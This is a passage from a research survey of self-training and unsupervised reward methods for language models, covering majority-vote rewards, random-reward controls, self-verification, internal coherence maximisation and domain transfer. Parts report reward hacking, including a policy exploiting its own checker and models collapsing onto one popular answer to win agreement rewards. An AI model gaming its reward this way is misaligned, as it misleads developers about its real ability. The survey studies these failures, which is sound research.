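In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. Each run changed the model's greedy answers to two unseen problems from wrong to correct. But the model had also learned to solve these two problems when trained on them directly, so its confidence was already a good guide there, and other unseen problems might not have benefited.

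*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for such gains. Each training step adds up the changes suggested by many problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but the damage becomes serious when many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

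A simple case is random error. Suppose each true reward of 0 or 1 has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{noisy}}] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, G_{\text{true}},$$

where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update from the true rewards. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the update points the same way on average but is only 40% as large. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips at this rate left the direction intact. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction was no longer right.

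Real majority votes behaved more like random errors. Across five models, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement precision. Of 76 problems where Qwen3 4B's majority answer was wrong, the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82%. But training on correct answers gave better final results, so small differences do build up over a full run.

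Averaging over a batch cannot explain the results of He and colleagues' single-problem runs, because there was only one problem in each. The sharpening itself may have carried over to other problems. If training makes a model more decisive in general, it helps on any unseen problem where the model's preferred response is right.

### Drift shared across problems

The idea that each problem sharpens separately doesn't explain why accuracy can collapse. If every problem simply settled on its own most common answer, final accuracy would be close to the share of problems where that answer was right. But Ye and colleagues found that models eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. (Training on labels from a stronger teacher can also reduce variety.)

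Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the collapse to a drift that all the problems share. Some changes to a model affect every answer in the same way, for example by making one number more likely whatever the question. Every problem adds to this shared change, but a change that affects only one problem is added to only when that problem comes up, which happens less often when there are more problems.

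Ding's basic model has $N$ yes-or-no problems. The policy answers "yes" to problem $i$ with probability $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$, where

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to one problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared part affects each answer. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

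which is positive if "yes" is in the lead and negative if "no" is. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems, the answers change at a rate of

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle.$$

The first term sharpens each problem's own answer and gets weaker as $N$ grows. The second is the shared drift, and it does not.

Suppose the model favours "yes" with 62% confidence on half the problems and "no" with 62% confidence on the other half. The pushes from the two groups cancel, so there is no shared drift. Now suppose random sampling tilts the model slightly towards "yes" on every problem, raising its confidence to 65% in the "yes" group and lowering it to 59% in the "no" group. The "yes" group then pushes with a strength of 0.068 and the "no" group with 0.044, and the difference tilts every problem further towards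 "yes".

This feedback lasts until the problems reach about 79% confidence. Beyond that point, becoming more confident weakens a problem's push, so a shared tilt shrinks. The outcome is a race between the growing tilt and the sharpening of individual problems. The critical number of problems, above which the tilt wins, is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big[F^\star / F(a)\big]},$$

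where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $a$ is the initial confidence measured as the size of $z_i$, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the strongest possible push.

For an initial confidence of $a = 0.5$, or 62%, $F(a)$ is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1 and noise of 0.01, the critical size is 4.61 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 900 problems. Halving the coupling raises the critical size to about 3,600. Keeping the coupling at 0.1 but starting at 73% confidence raises it to about 8,000. If all the problems start above 79%, this model predicts no collapse at any size.

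In simulations with the same confidence and coupling, the threshold was about 536 problems. The formula leaves out a constant, and the noise in the simulations came from actual sampling rather than being fixed at 0.01. The simulated threshold happens to be close to the size at which He and colleagues saw reward hacking, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling for the simulation and did not measure it in a language model.

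The predicted relationships matched the results better than the exact number did. When Ding increased the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28, the threshold fell from 5,750 problems to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. Models that started above 79% confidence never changed an answer, even in much longer runs.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare two sums of three digits. A version designed to cancel any shared push towards the same answer collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared push back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared push can cause the collapse, at least in a small network.

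Predicting whether a particular network would collapse was much harder. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements taken before training, was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network should have been almost completely safe but collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Prediction is hard partly because the links between problems change as a network learns. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

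Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the overall mix of "yes" and "no" answers balanced. The Transformer then gave both answers about equally often, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had settled on an arbitrary rule for choosing between them.

Ye and colleagues' remedy for language models still calculates the reward from agreement, but it doesn't train directly on the tokens of the final answer. The policy therefore can't increase its reward just by learning to end with a popular number, and more of the training goes into the reasoning. With an added step that compares pairs of responses, this method raised the average score of Qwen2.5 7B to 43.3%, close to the 43.9% from training with correct answers, and training stayed stable in their tests. The result fits Ding's account, since a general preference for one answer is a shared direction, but it doesn't test the theory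 directly.

Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel across problems does not necessarily conflict with Ding's results. Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of individual updates, and their detailed measurements of shared error cover the start of training and the first 20 steps. Ding's drift starts as a tiny random tilt and builds up over many updates. Both accounts predict trouble when errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

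### Random rewards as a control

A rise in accuracy after training does not prove that the votes contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the correct answers with progressively worse signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
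|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of success | 21.4 |
| Answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced a gain nearly four-fifths as large as the gain from majority voting. The votes may still have helped, but for this model and test, at most about 6 of the 27 points gained with majority voting went beyond what random rewards achieved.

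Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this 65% of the time, even though it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 61% when it used code and 35% when it did not. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to as much as 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

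A random reward can strengthen a model's habits even though good and bad responses are equally likely to receive it. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 before clipping applies, but clipping stops it from falling much below 0.72. For a rare token with a probability of 0.01, the limits are 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

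The same rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo models. Even for Qwen2.5-Math, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

That contrast suggests that the model may have seen some of the older test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math 7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. In one study it covers, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test with no previously seen problems. Another study argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards for other reasons. The review considers the question open.

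The effect also appears outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on meaningless strings of tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone seems to have brought out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

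Many studies of majority voting rely on Qwen models. Ye and colleagues showed that accuracy improved, but they did not compare against a random reward, so their results do not show how much the votes contributed. Wilson and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence that votes carry real information. The updates from votes consistently matched those from correct answers, while updates from random rewards have no preferred direction on average. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new rewards on several model families and including a random reward as a control.

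### Checking answers on Countdown

A model can also reward itself by checking its answers instead of counting votes. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can make 29 as 3 × 8 + 5. As with integrals, a solution is much easier to check than to find.

The model wrote expressions for about 4,000 puzzles and was then prompted to judge whether each one followed the rules and reached the target. Its verdict was the reward. He et al. compared this self-verification with the trajectory-level confidence reward and with true rewards from a program. Self-verification led to higher accuracy than the confidence reward in both Qwen3 models they tested, which have 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

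The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the checker. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. In majority-vote training, reward accuracy did not recover once it began to fall. This difference makes sense because a wrong answer can win a vote if the model gives it often enough, whereas a correct check for 29 rejects an expression that equals 30 however often the model writes it.

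He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, although the model did the checking. The rules of arithmetic are independent of the model, so the reward's accuracy depends on how well the model applies them. The instruction-trained version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version succeeded with only one of them, and a developer would have needed verdicts known to be correct to find out which.

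## Labels chosen for mutual consistency: unsupervised elicitation

A majority vote or a self-check deals with one problem at a time, whereas *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) looks for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "response A is more helpful than response B". It searches for the true/false labels that the model can best predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On several tasks, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. Later tests showed that much simpler methods achieve most of the same gain, and that methods of this kind can settle on the wrong concept without any sign of the error.

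### Scoring and searching for labels

For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ICM tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, a program hides the label, puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt, and reads the probability that the model $\theta$ assigns to the hidden label. $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50.

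Twenty claims already allow more than a million sets of labels, so ICM uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims.
2. Pick another claim, or revisit a labelled one, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and choose the best-scoring one.
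4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower the temperature $T$ and repeat from step 2.

The temperature $T$ falls from 10 to 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, a 0.7% chance when $T$ reaches 1, and practically none at the end.

This example uses four claims: (1) 7 × 8 = 54, (2) 7 × 8 = 56, (3) 6 × 9 = 56 and (4) 6 × 9 = 54. The table uses invented probabilities.

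| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 each | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 each | 2 | −12.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | −171.5 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.2 each | 0 | −321.9 |

Suppose the search starts by wrongly labelling claim 1 true. It then picks claim 2, which the model also labels true, and the two labels contradict each other. The consistent pair that best fits the model's knowledge has claim 1 false and claim 2 true, so the search changes claim 1 to false. It then labels claims 3 and 4 in the same way.

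The main danger is that the search labels everything true, because the model can easily predict the next label in a run of identical ones. Here the all-true set loses only because of its contradictions, and the margin is small. If the model gave each "true" a probability of 0.96, that set would score highest. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, the search almost always ended with identical labels on the Alpaca dataset but rarely did on TruthfulQA.

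### The information in a shared pattern

A model may recognise the correct set of labels even when it is unsure about each claim separately. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 55% on each of 100 claims. The correct labels then total 86 bits, measured as $-\log_2$ of their probability, which is not much less than the 100 bits for coin tosses. Now suppose that, after seeing about ten correct labels, the model infers the rule behind them and predicts the rest with 95% confidence. Ten labels at one bit each and 90 at 0.074 bits each total only about 17 bits. Random labels follow no rule, so they still total about 100 bits. The extra information comes from pretraining, which lets the model recognise the rule once it has enough examples.

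Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, turn this idea into a theory. They call the log of the joint probability of all the answers their coherence, and treat it as a measure of how simple a set of answers is to the model. For a complete set of answers $\ell$ with probability $P(\ell)$, they subtract a penalty from its accuracy on $N$ trusted labels:

$$\mathrm{reg}(\ell) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\ell) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

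where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the resulting guarantee fails. With 100 trusted labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.45 for a set that costs 17 bits and 1.01 for one that costs 100 bits, which leaves no guarantee at all. They prove that the best worst-case bound of this type comes from the probabilities closest to the process that produces the true answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best practical source of them.

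The theorem assumes some trusted labels. With $N = 0$ the penalty is undefined, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the method works without any. Their measure also predicts each label from the ones before it, while ICM predicts each from all the others, so the two can rank labels differently. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance to two claims both being true and a 10% chance to both being false. Qiu and colleagues' measure gives the joint probability, which is nine times higher for "true, true" than for "false, false". ICM's mutual predictability rates the two equally, because each label is perfectly predictable from the other in both cases.

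Neither measure can identify which rule the developer intended. For example, the rule "the longer response is better" gives the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" opposite labels for every pair, so its labels never contradict each other. If the model can easily detect length, it may predict these labels better than labels based on helpfulness. The search would then return a highly coherent set of labels based on length. Adding more unlabelled pairs of the same kind would only make that pattern clearer.

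### Comparison with correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The training sets for the first three tasks had 2,048–2,560 examples each. The table shows percentage accuracy on separate test examples.

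| Task | Before | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 (crowdsourced) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 65 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and beat crowdsourced labels on Alpaca. It also beat labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained on a great deal of human feedback. An older unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches inside the model for a direction that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores. It reached only 53–67% on the first three tasks.

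The gender task stands in for work that models do better than people. Five hired annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, guessed the writers' genders from pairs of posts. Training on ICM's labels gave significantly better results than training on theirs. The writers' genders were on record, so the researchers could measure accuracy even though people do the task poorly.

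To test whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels, Wen and colleagues corrupted labels at random to match ICM's accuracy exactly. Models learned substantially less from the corrupted labels. ICM's errors are probably ones the model would have made anyway, so learning from them changes little, whereas random errors obscure the rule. The result may therefore be compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that random reward errors do little damage. The same explanation implies that ICM is unlikely to correct a mistake the model holds firmly.

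Starting ICM with entirely wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in performance on TruthfulQA. ICM has more trouble with concepts that the model does not already represent strongly. It failed to find the intended rule when that rule was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It would have the same problem with a person's unusual taste or a company's house style.

### A reward model and an assistant without preference labels

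The basic search must fit many labelled examples into one prompt, which is impractical for long conversations. For these, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. They repeated this for every part and fixed contradictions by trusting the label in each group that the model was most confident in.

In an early version of the experiment, the researchers labelled 6,000 conversation pairs with ICM, trained a first reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model, trained on the全 set, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A policy trained with the final reward model won 60% of comparisons with a policy trained on the human-label reward model. Another of Anthropic's reward models judged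 these comparisons, so the win rate is weaker evidence than the human comparisons in Google's study.

The revised version tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the result for Sonnet was less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 pairs, ICM's Sonnet reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench and scored below one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap came partly from two hard sets of questions, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM's reward models did beat ones trained on only 512 human labels, by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for Haiku. The final assistant matched its human-label counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

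High-quality human labels therefore helped the stronger model more than ICM did, at least when there were thousands of them. Wen and colleagues expect this to change once models far exceed people at the tasks, which is plausible, but their results with Claude do not show it yet.

### Replication with simpler methods

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried to reproduce the results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at around 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems to the team. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse on Alpaca, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

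The team then tested methods that need less compute on GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and a prompt full of correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples show the model the task and the answer format. A better method, consistent bootstrapping, asks the model for labels, removes contradictions, and uses the results as examples in the next prompt. After two rounds it closed 83–100% of the gap, and fine-tuning with this method closed 91–99%.

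Low starting scores made the original gains look larger. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is " led to a distance in kilometres. In the replication, the untrained model scored about 75% on the gender task, up from 65% in the original, while correct labels gave about 78%. The replication team was unsure how much of the difference between the untrained scores came from the prompts. Either way, the model could already do most of the task on which ICM had appeared to reveal a hidden ability.

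The consistency rule for TruthfulQA has a more serious flaw because it uses the correct labels. It requires two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their *correct* labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and four wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires all four to have the same label, so a model that marks London false because it is a capital must also mark Saint Petersburg false, even if it would otherwise have labeled that answer wrongly. ICM's 90.9% on this task is therefore not a fully unsupervised result.

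The simple methods also stopped matching fine-tuning on correct labels when there was more data. As the training sets grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points. Most of the simple methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. With 30,000 correct labels, a model probably learns something that it can't learn from its own labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size because it was too slow. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

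### Moral judgements and the values of different groups

The search has given good results on questions of value, where correct labels are harder to define. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open models. On everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time. Results varied with the kind of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant.

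The test of social bias, which checks whether a model affirms the human rights of 213 groups, is less convincing. ICM cut the failure rate from 12.0% for the pretrained models to 4.1%, but a model that always answered "true" would never fail this test, and that is the shortcut mutual predictability is most prone to.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. For each group, they prompted the model with ICM's labels for some survey questions and asked it about others. With Llama 3.1 70B, this gave 71.7% accuracy across 13 countries, compared with 71.2% using the real survey answers. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse, which supports Wen and colleagues' result with corrupted labels.

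The average result does not hold for every group and model. ICM brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. The smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, did worse with ICM than with no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contain too little about some populations. When they fixed four labels for Nigeria to the real survey answers, accuracy rose by 33 points but the coherence score fell. A developer relying on the score alone would therefore have kept the less accurate labels.

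### Conspicuous features and silent failure

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which truth is not the most obvious pattern. They were following up a 2023 study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which CCS labelled claims by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them. They used CCS and other probes of the model's internal activity, along with bootstrapping instead of ICM. Bootstrapping takes less compute than ICM and produces labels of similar accuracy.

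Adding a character who endorsed one of two solutions at random lowered most methods' accuracy on GSM8K by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model.

The methods also had trouble with natural data, where stating the intended concept in the prompt was often not enough to make the labels track it. When prompted to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When the prompt called for labels of sexual explicitness in comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness, though bootstrapping was an exception.

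Another dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but all the unsupervised methods were too confident about the politics. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, so its labels were perfectly consistent with one another.

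Combining several unsupervised predictors or adding labels from an easier task sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with. Their example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

### Human input and transfer to new domains

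Although nobody labelled the training examples for ICM, people made many decisions that shaped the result. They chose the tasks, worded the claims, and decided which labels contradict each other. To pair each man's post with a woman's in the gender task, someone had to know the writers' genders. The standard datasets were also roughly balanced between true and false, which a developer with unlabelled data could not ensure. Wen and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ by the speed of the search, avoiding the common practice of tuning for accuracy on labelled data. Every reported accuracy still depends on correct or human labels for the test examples. Wen and colleagues also say that people would have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

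Wen and colleagues' four main tasks did not test transfer, because the training and test examples came from the same datasets. RewardBench and the assistant's tests used different material from the training data, but the training conversations were so varied that it is hard to call the test material a new domain. Alizadeh and colleagues planned to test models outside their training distribution, but their results cover each moral framework separately, without training on one and testing on another. A developer could avoid the need for labels to transfer by running ICM directly on unlabelled examples from the target domain, but ICM would work only if the intended concept stands out to the model in that domain.

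Canavan and colleagues ran one clear transfer test with labels from an easy task. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one 87% of the time. No unsupervised method did as well when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's figure was only 67%.

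## Moving to a new domain with no human labels: the 2026 Sheffield study

A developer entering a new domain may have plenty of text from it but no record of which responses people prefer. Karouzos and colleagues at the University of Sheffield compared several ways of using such text. The most successful was to have a larger model write responses in the new domain and train a smaller model on them. This greatly raised the smaller model's win rates but also made its summaries much more alike. The win rates came from an AI judge that nearly always chose the larger model's writing over the human references.

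### The domains and the training options

The study covers three changes of domain:

| Task | Source domain, with human preferences | Target domain, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | CNN/DailyMail news articles |
| Answering questions | An engineering forum | A cooking forum |
| Responding safely | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm |

The researchers trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so outsiders can check whether the data contains the test material. Besides SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO, the researchers tested two other methods that learn from a fixed dataset. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single responses marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) trains the model to imitate the winning response while penalising the losing one,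 and needs no reference model.

A developer with unranked target text had these options:

- **Ignore it.** Run both SFT and preference training on the source domain.
- **Imitate it.** Include the target dataset's own responses in SFT, then run preference training on source preferences.
- **Pseudo-label it.** Use a teacher model's responses to the target prompts for both stages.

For pseudo-labelling, the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote three responses to each target prompt, and each one was automatically labelled as better than the dataset's own response, such as a news website's highlights. The signal therefore comes from a model almost nine times the policy's size, not from the policy's own confidence or the agreement among its own responses. DPO, KTO and ORPO trained on these labels directly, while PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on them.

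### From Reddit posts to news articles

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each trained model's summaries with human-written references. The table gives Llama's win rates in per cent.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
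| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT on both domains, then DPO on Reddit | 87.72 | 68.50 | 19.22 |
| SFT on news pseudo-labels | 95.70 | 83.37 | 12.33 |
| SFT and DPO on news pseudo-labels | 95.79 | 78.50 | 17.29 |
| SFT and GRPO on news pseudo-labels | 87.16 | 80.19 | 6.97 |

All three kinds of preference training on Reddit improved the news summaries by more than 20 points over SFT on Reddit. This agrees with the transfer that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020.

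DPO and GRPO have win rates on news that differ by less than a point. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO transfers poorly and GRPO well, because DPO's gap between Reddit and news is about eight times as large. But DPO's gap is larger because it gained another 27 points on Reddit that did not carry over to news. PPO's negative gap is even weaker evidence of good transfer, since its summaries of Reddit posts were no better than the untrained model's. A developer who cares only about news would have little reason to prefer any of the three.

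Imitating some news summaries before DPO raised the news win rate by another 10 points, to 68.50%. The order of training also mattered. SFT on news and then Reddit gave 56.40% on news, while the reverse order gave only 35.22%, even though it finished with news. The researchers suggest that early exposure to news sets the style, while late exposure disrupts the summarising skill the model learned from Reddit. Adding DPO on Reddit to the better order raised the result to 65.56%. None of these runs needed rankings of news summaries, but they did need news summaries written by people.

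### Why fixed pairs tend to specialise

DPO trains on the same pairs of winning and losing responses throughout. Its loss falls whenever the policy makes a winner more likely relative to its loser, whatever feature separates the two. On Reddit, that feature might be a chatty first-person voice, which doesn't help with a news report.

The pressure to exploit such features is strong. At the study's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's formula gives the winner a 90% chance of being preferred only when

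$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\ln 9}{0.1} \approx 22.$$

Training must therefore raise the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over a 40-token summary, that is a factor of about 1.7 per token, enough to change the style of the whole text.

PPO and GRPO score new summaries from the policy, so if it starts to overuse a mannerism, the reward model can give those summaries a lower score. DPO doesn't use the policy's new summaries, so it can't make that correction. Scoring new summaries is still limited by the quality of the reward model, which was trained on the same Reddit pairs.

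DPO also used a learning rate ten times that of PPO and GRPO, which may have moved its policy further. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because KTO used a slightly lower learning rate than GRPO and still had a gap of about 30 points or more.

OLMo is an exception to the pattern. After SFT and DPO on Reddit, it won 40.74% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.70% on news, close to the untrained model's 41.78% and 39.14%. The gap was small because OLMo had learned almost nothing. GRPO had a gap of 8.30 points, mainly because it improved OLMo's Reddit summaries by 9 points. When the SFT stage also included news, OLMo was still at about 41% after that stage, but DPO on Reddit then raised it to 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news. Given this jump, the starting point or the training settings may matter as much as the choice between fixed pairs and fresh samples.

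Other research also contradicts a simple rule. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the original LLaMA 7B on general instructions and safety data, then tested it on other material. From general instructions to Reddit summaries, PPO's conciseness score fell by 8–10 points, while DPO's rose by 5–10 and KTO's by 11–13. DPO and KTO had scored low for conciseness on the general instructions, so they had more room to improve. But in the same study, these two methods, which learn from fixed data, also held up best on factual accuracy outside the training material.

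### How much came from the teacher and how much from the domain

Pseudo-labelling introduces both better-written responses and material from the target domain. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues ran a control that used the teacher's responses to source-domain prompts. DPO on these responses reached 62.88% on news, compared with 58.09% for human preferences on Reddit and 78.50% for the teacher's responses to news articles. Using the teacher's responses therefore added about 5 points, and taking them from the target domain added almost 16 more.

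The amount of data made little difference. Cutting the pseudo-labelled news data to 10% lowered DPO's win rate on news from 78.50% to 77.08%, while SFT's rose slightly, from 83.37% to 83.68%, and KTO's from 83.01% to 84.38%. The full set has 287,000 articles, so the smaller one has about 29,000, less than a third of the number of Reddit pairs, which means pseudo-labelling's advantage did not come from using more data.

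Transfer was much easier in the other direction, from news to Reddit. The policy that imitated the teacher's news summaries won 95.70% of comparisons on Reddit, more than the policy trained on Reddit with DPO. The news articles average 760 tokens and the Reddit posts 310. Learning to condense long texts may prepare a model for short ones better than the reverse, though the study doesn't test this.

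The ranking in these pseudo-labels contributed little. SFT uses only the teacher's responses, not the losing ones, yet it gave Llama its best pseudo-labelled result, apart from small differences between training sizes. Adding DPO lowered Llama's win rate by about 5 points, and adding KTO or ORPO made almost no difference. With OLMo, DPO did slightly better than SFT, at 72.26% against 70.54%. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that, with GPT-4 as the teacher, imitating its answers worked as well as learning from its rankings. A developer who can run a good teacher on target prompts may not need to construct preference pairs.

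Training on pseudo-labels also treats every win as certain. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of reward models for music, found that a model trained only on AI labels agreed with people about musical quality 71.0% of the time but was overconfident when wrong. Further training on human preferences raised agreement to 75.2%, hardly better than the 75.0% from human preferences alone. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 100% for each winner, raised the final figure to 77.8%. The AI labels became useful once smoothing made the model less confident in them, but the model still needed human preferences to reach 77.8%.

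### The loss of variety

The researchers measured variety with Kirk and colleagues' method, using news articles. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same article, so identical summaries score 0. These are the scores for Llama:

| Training data | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
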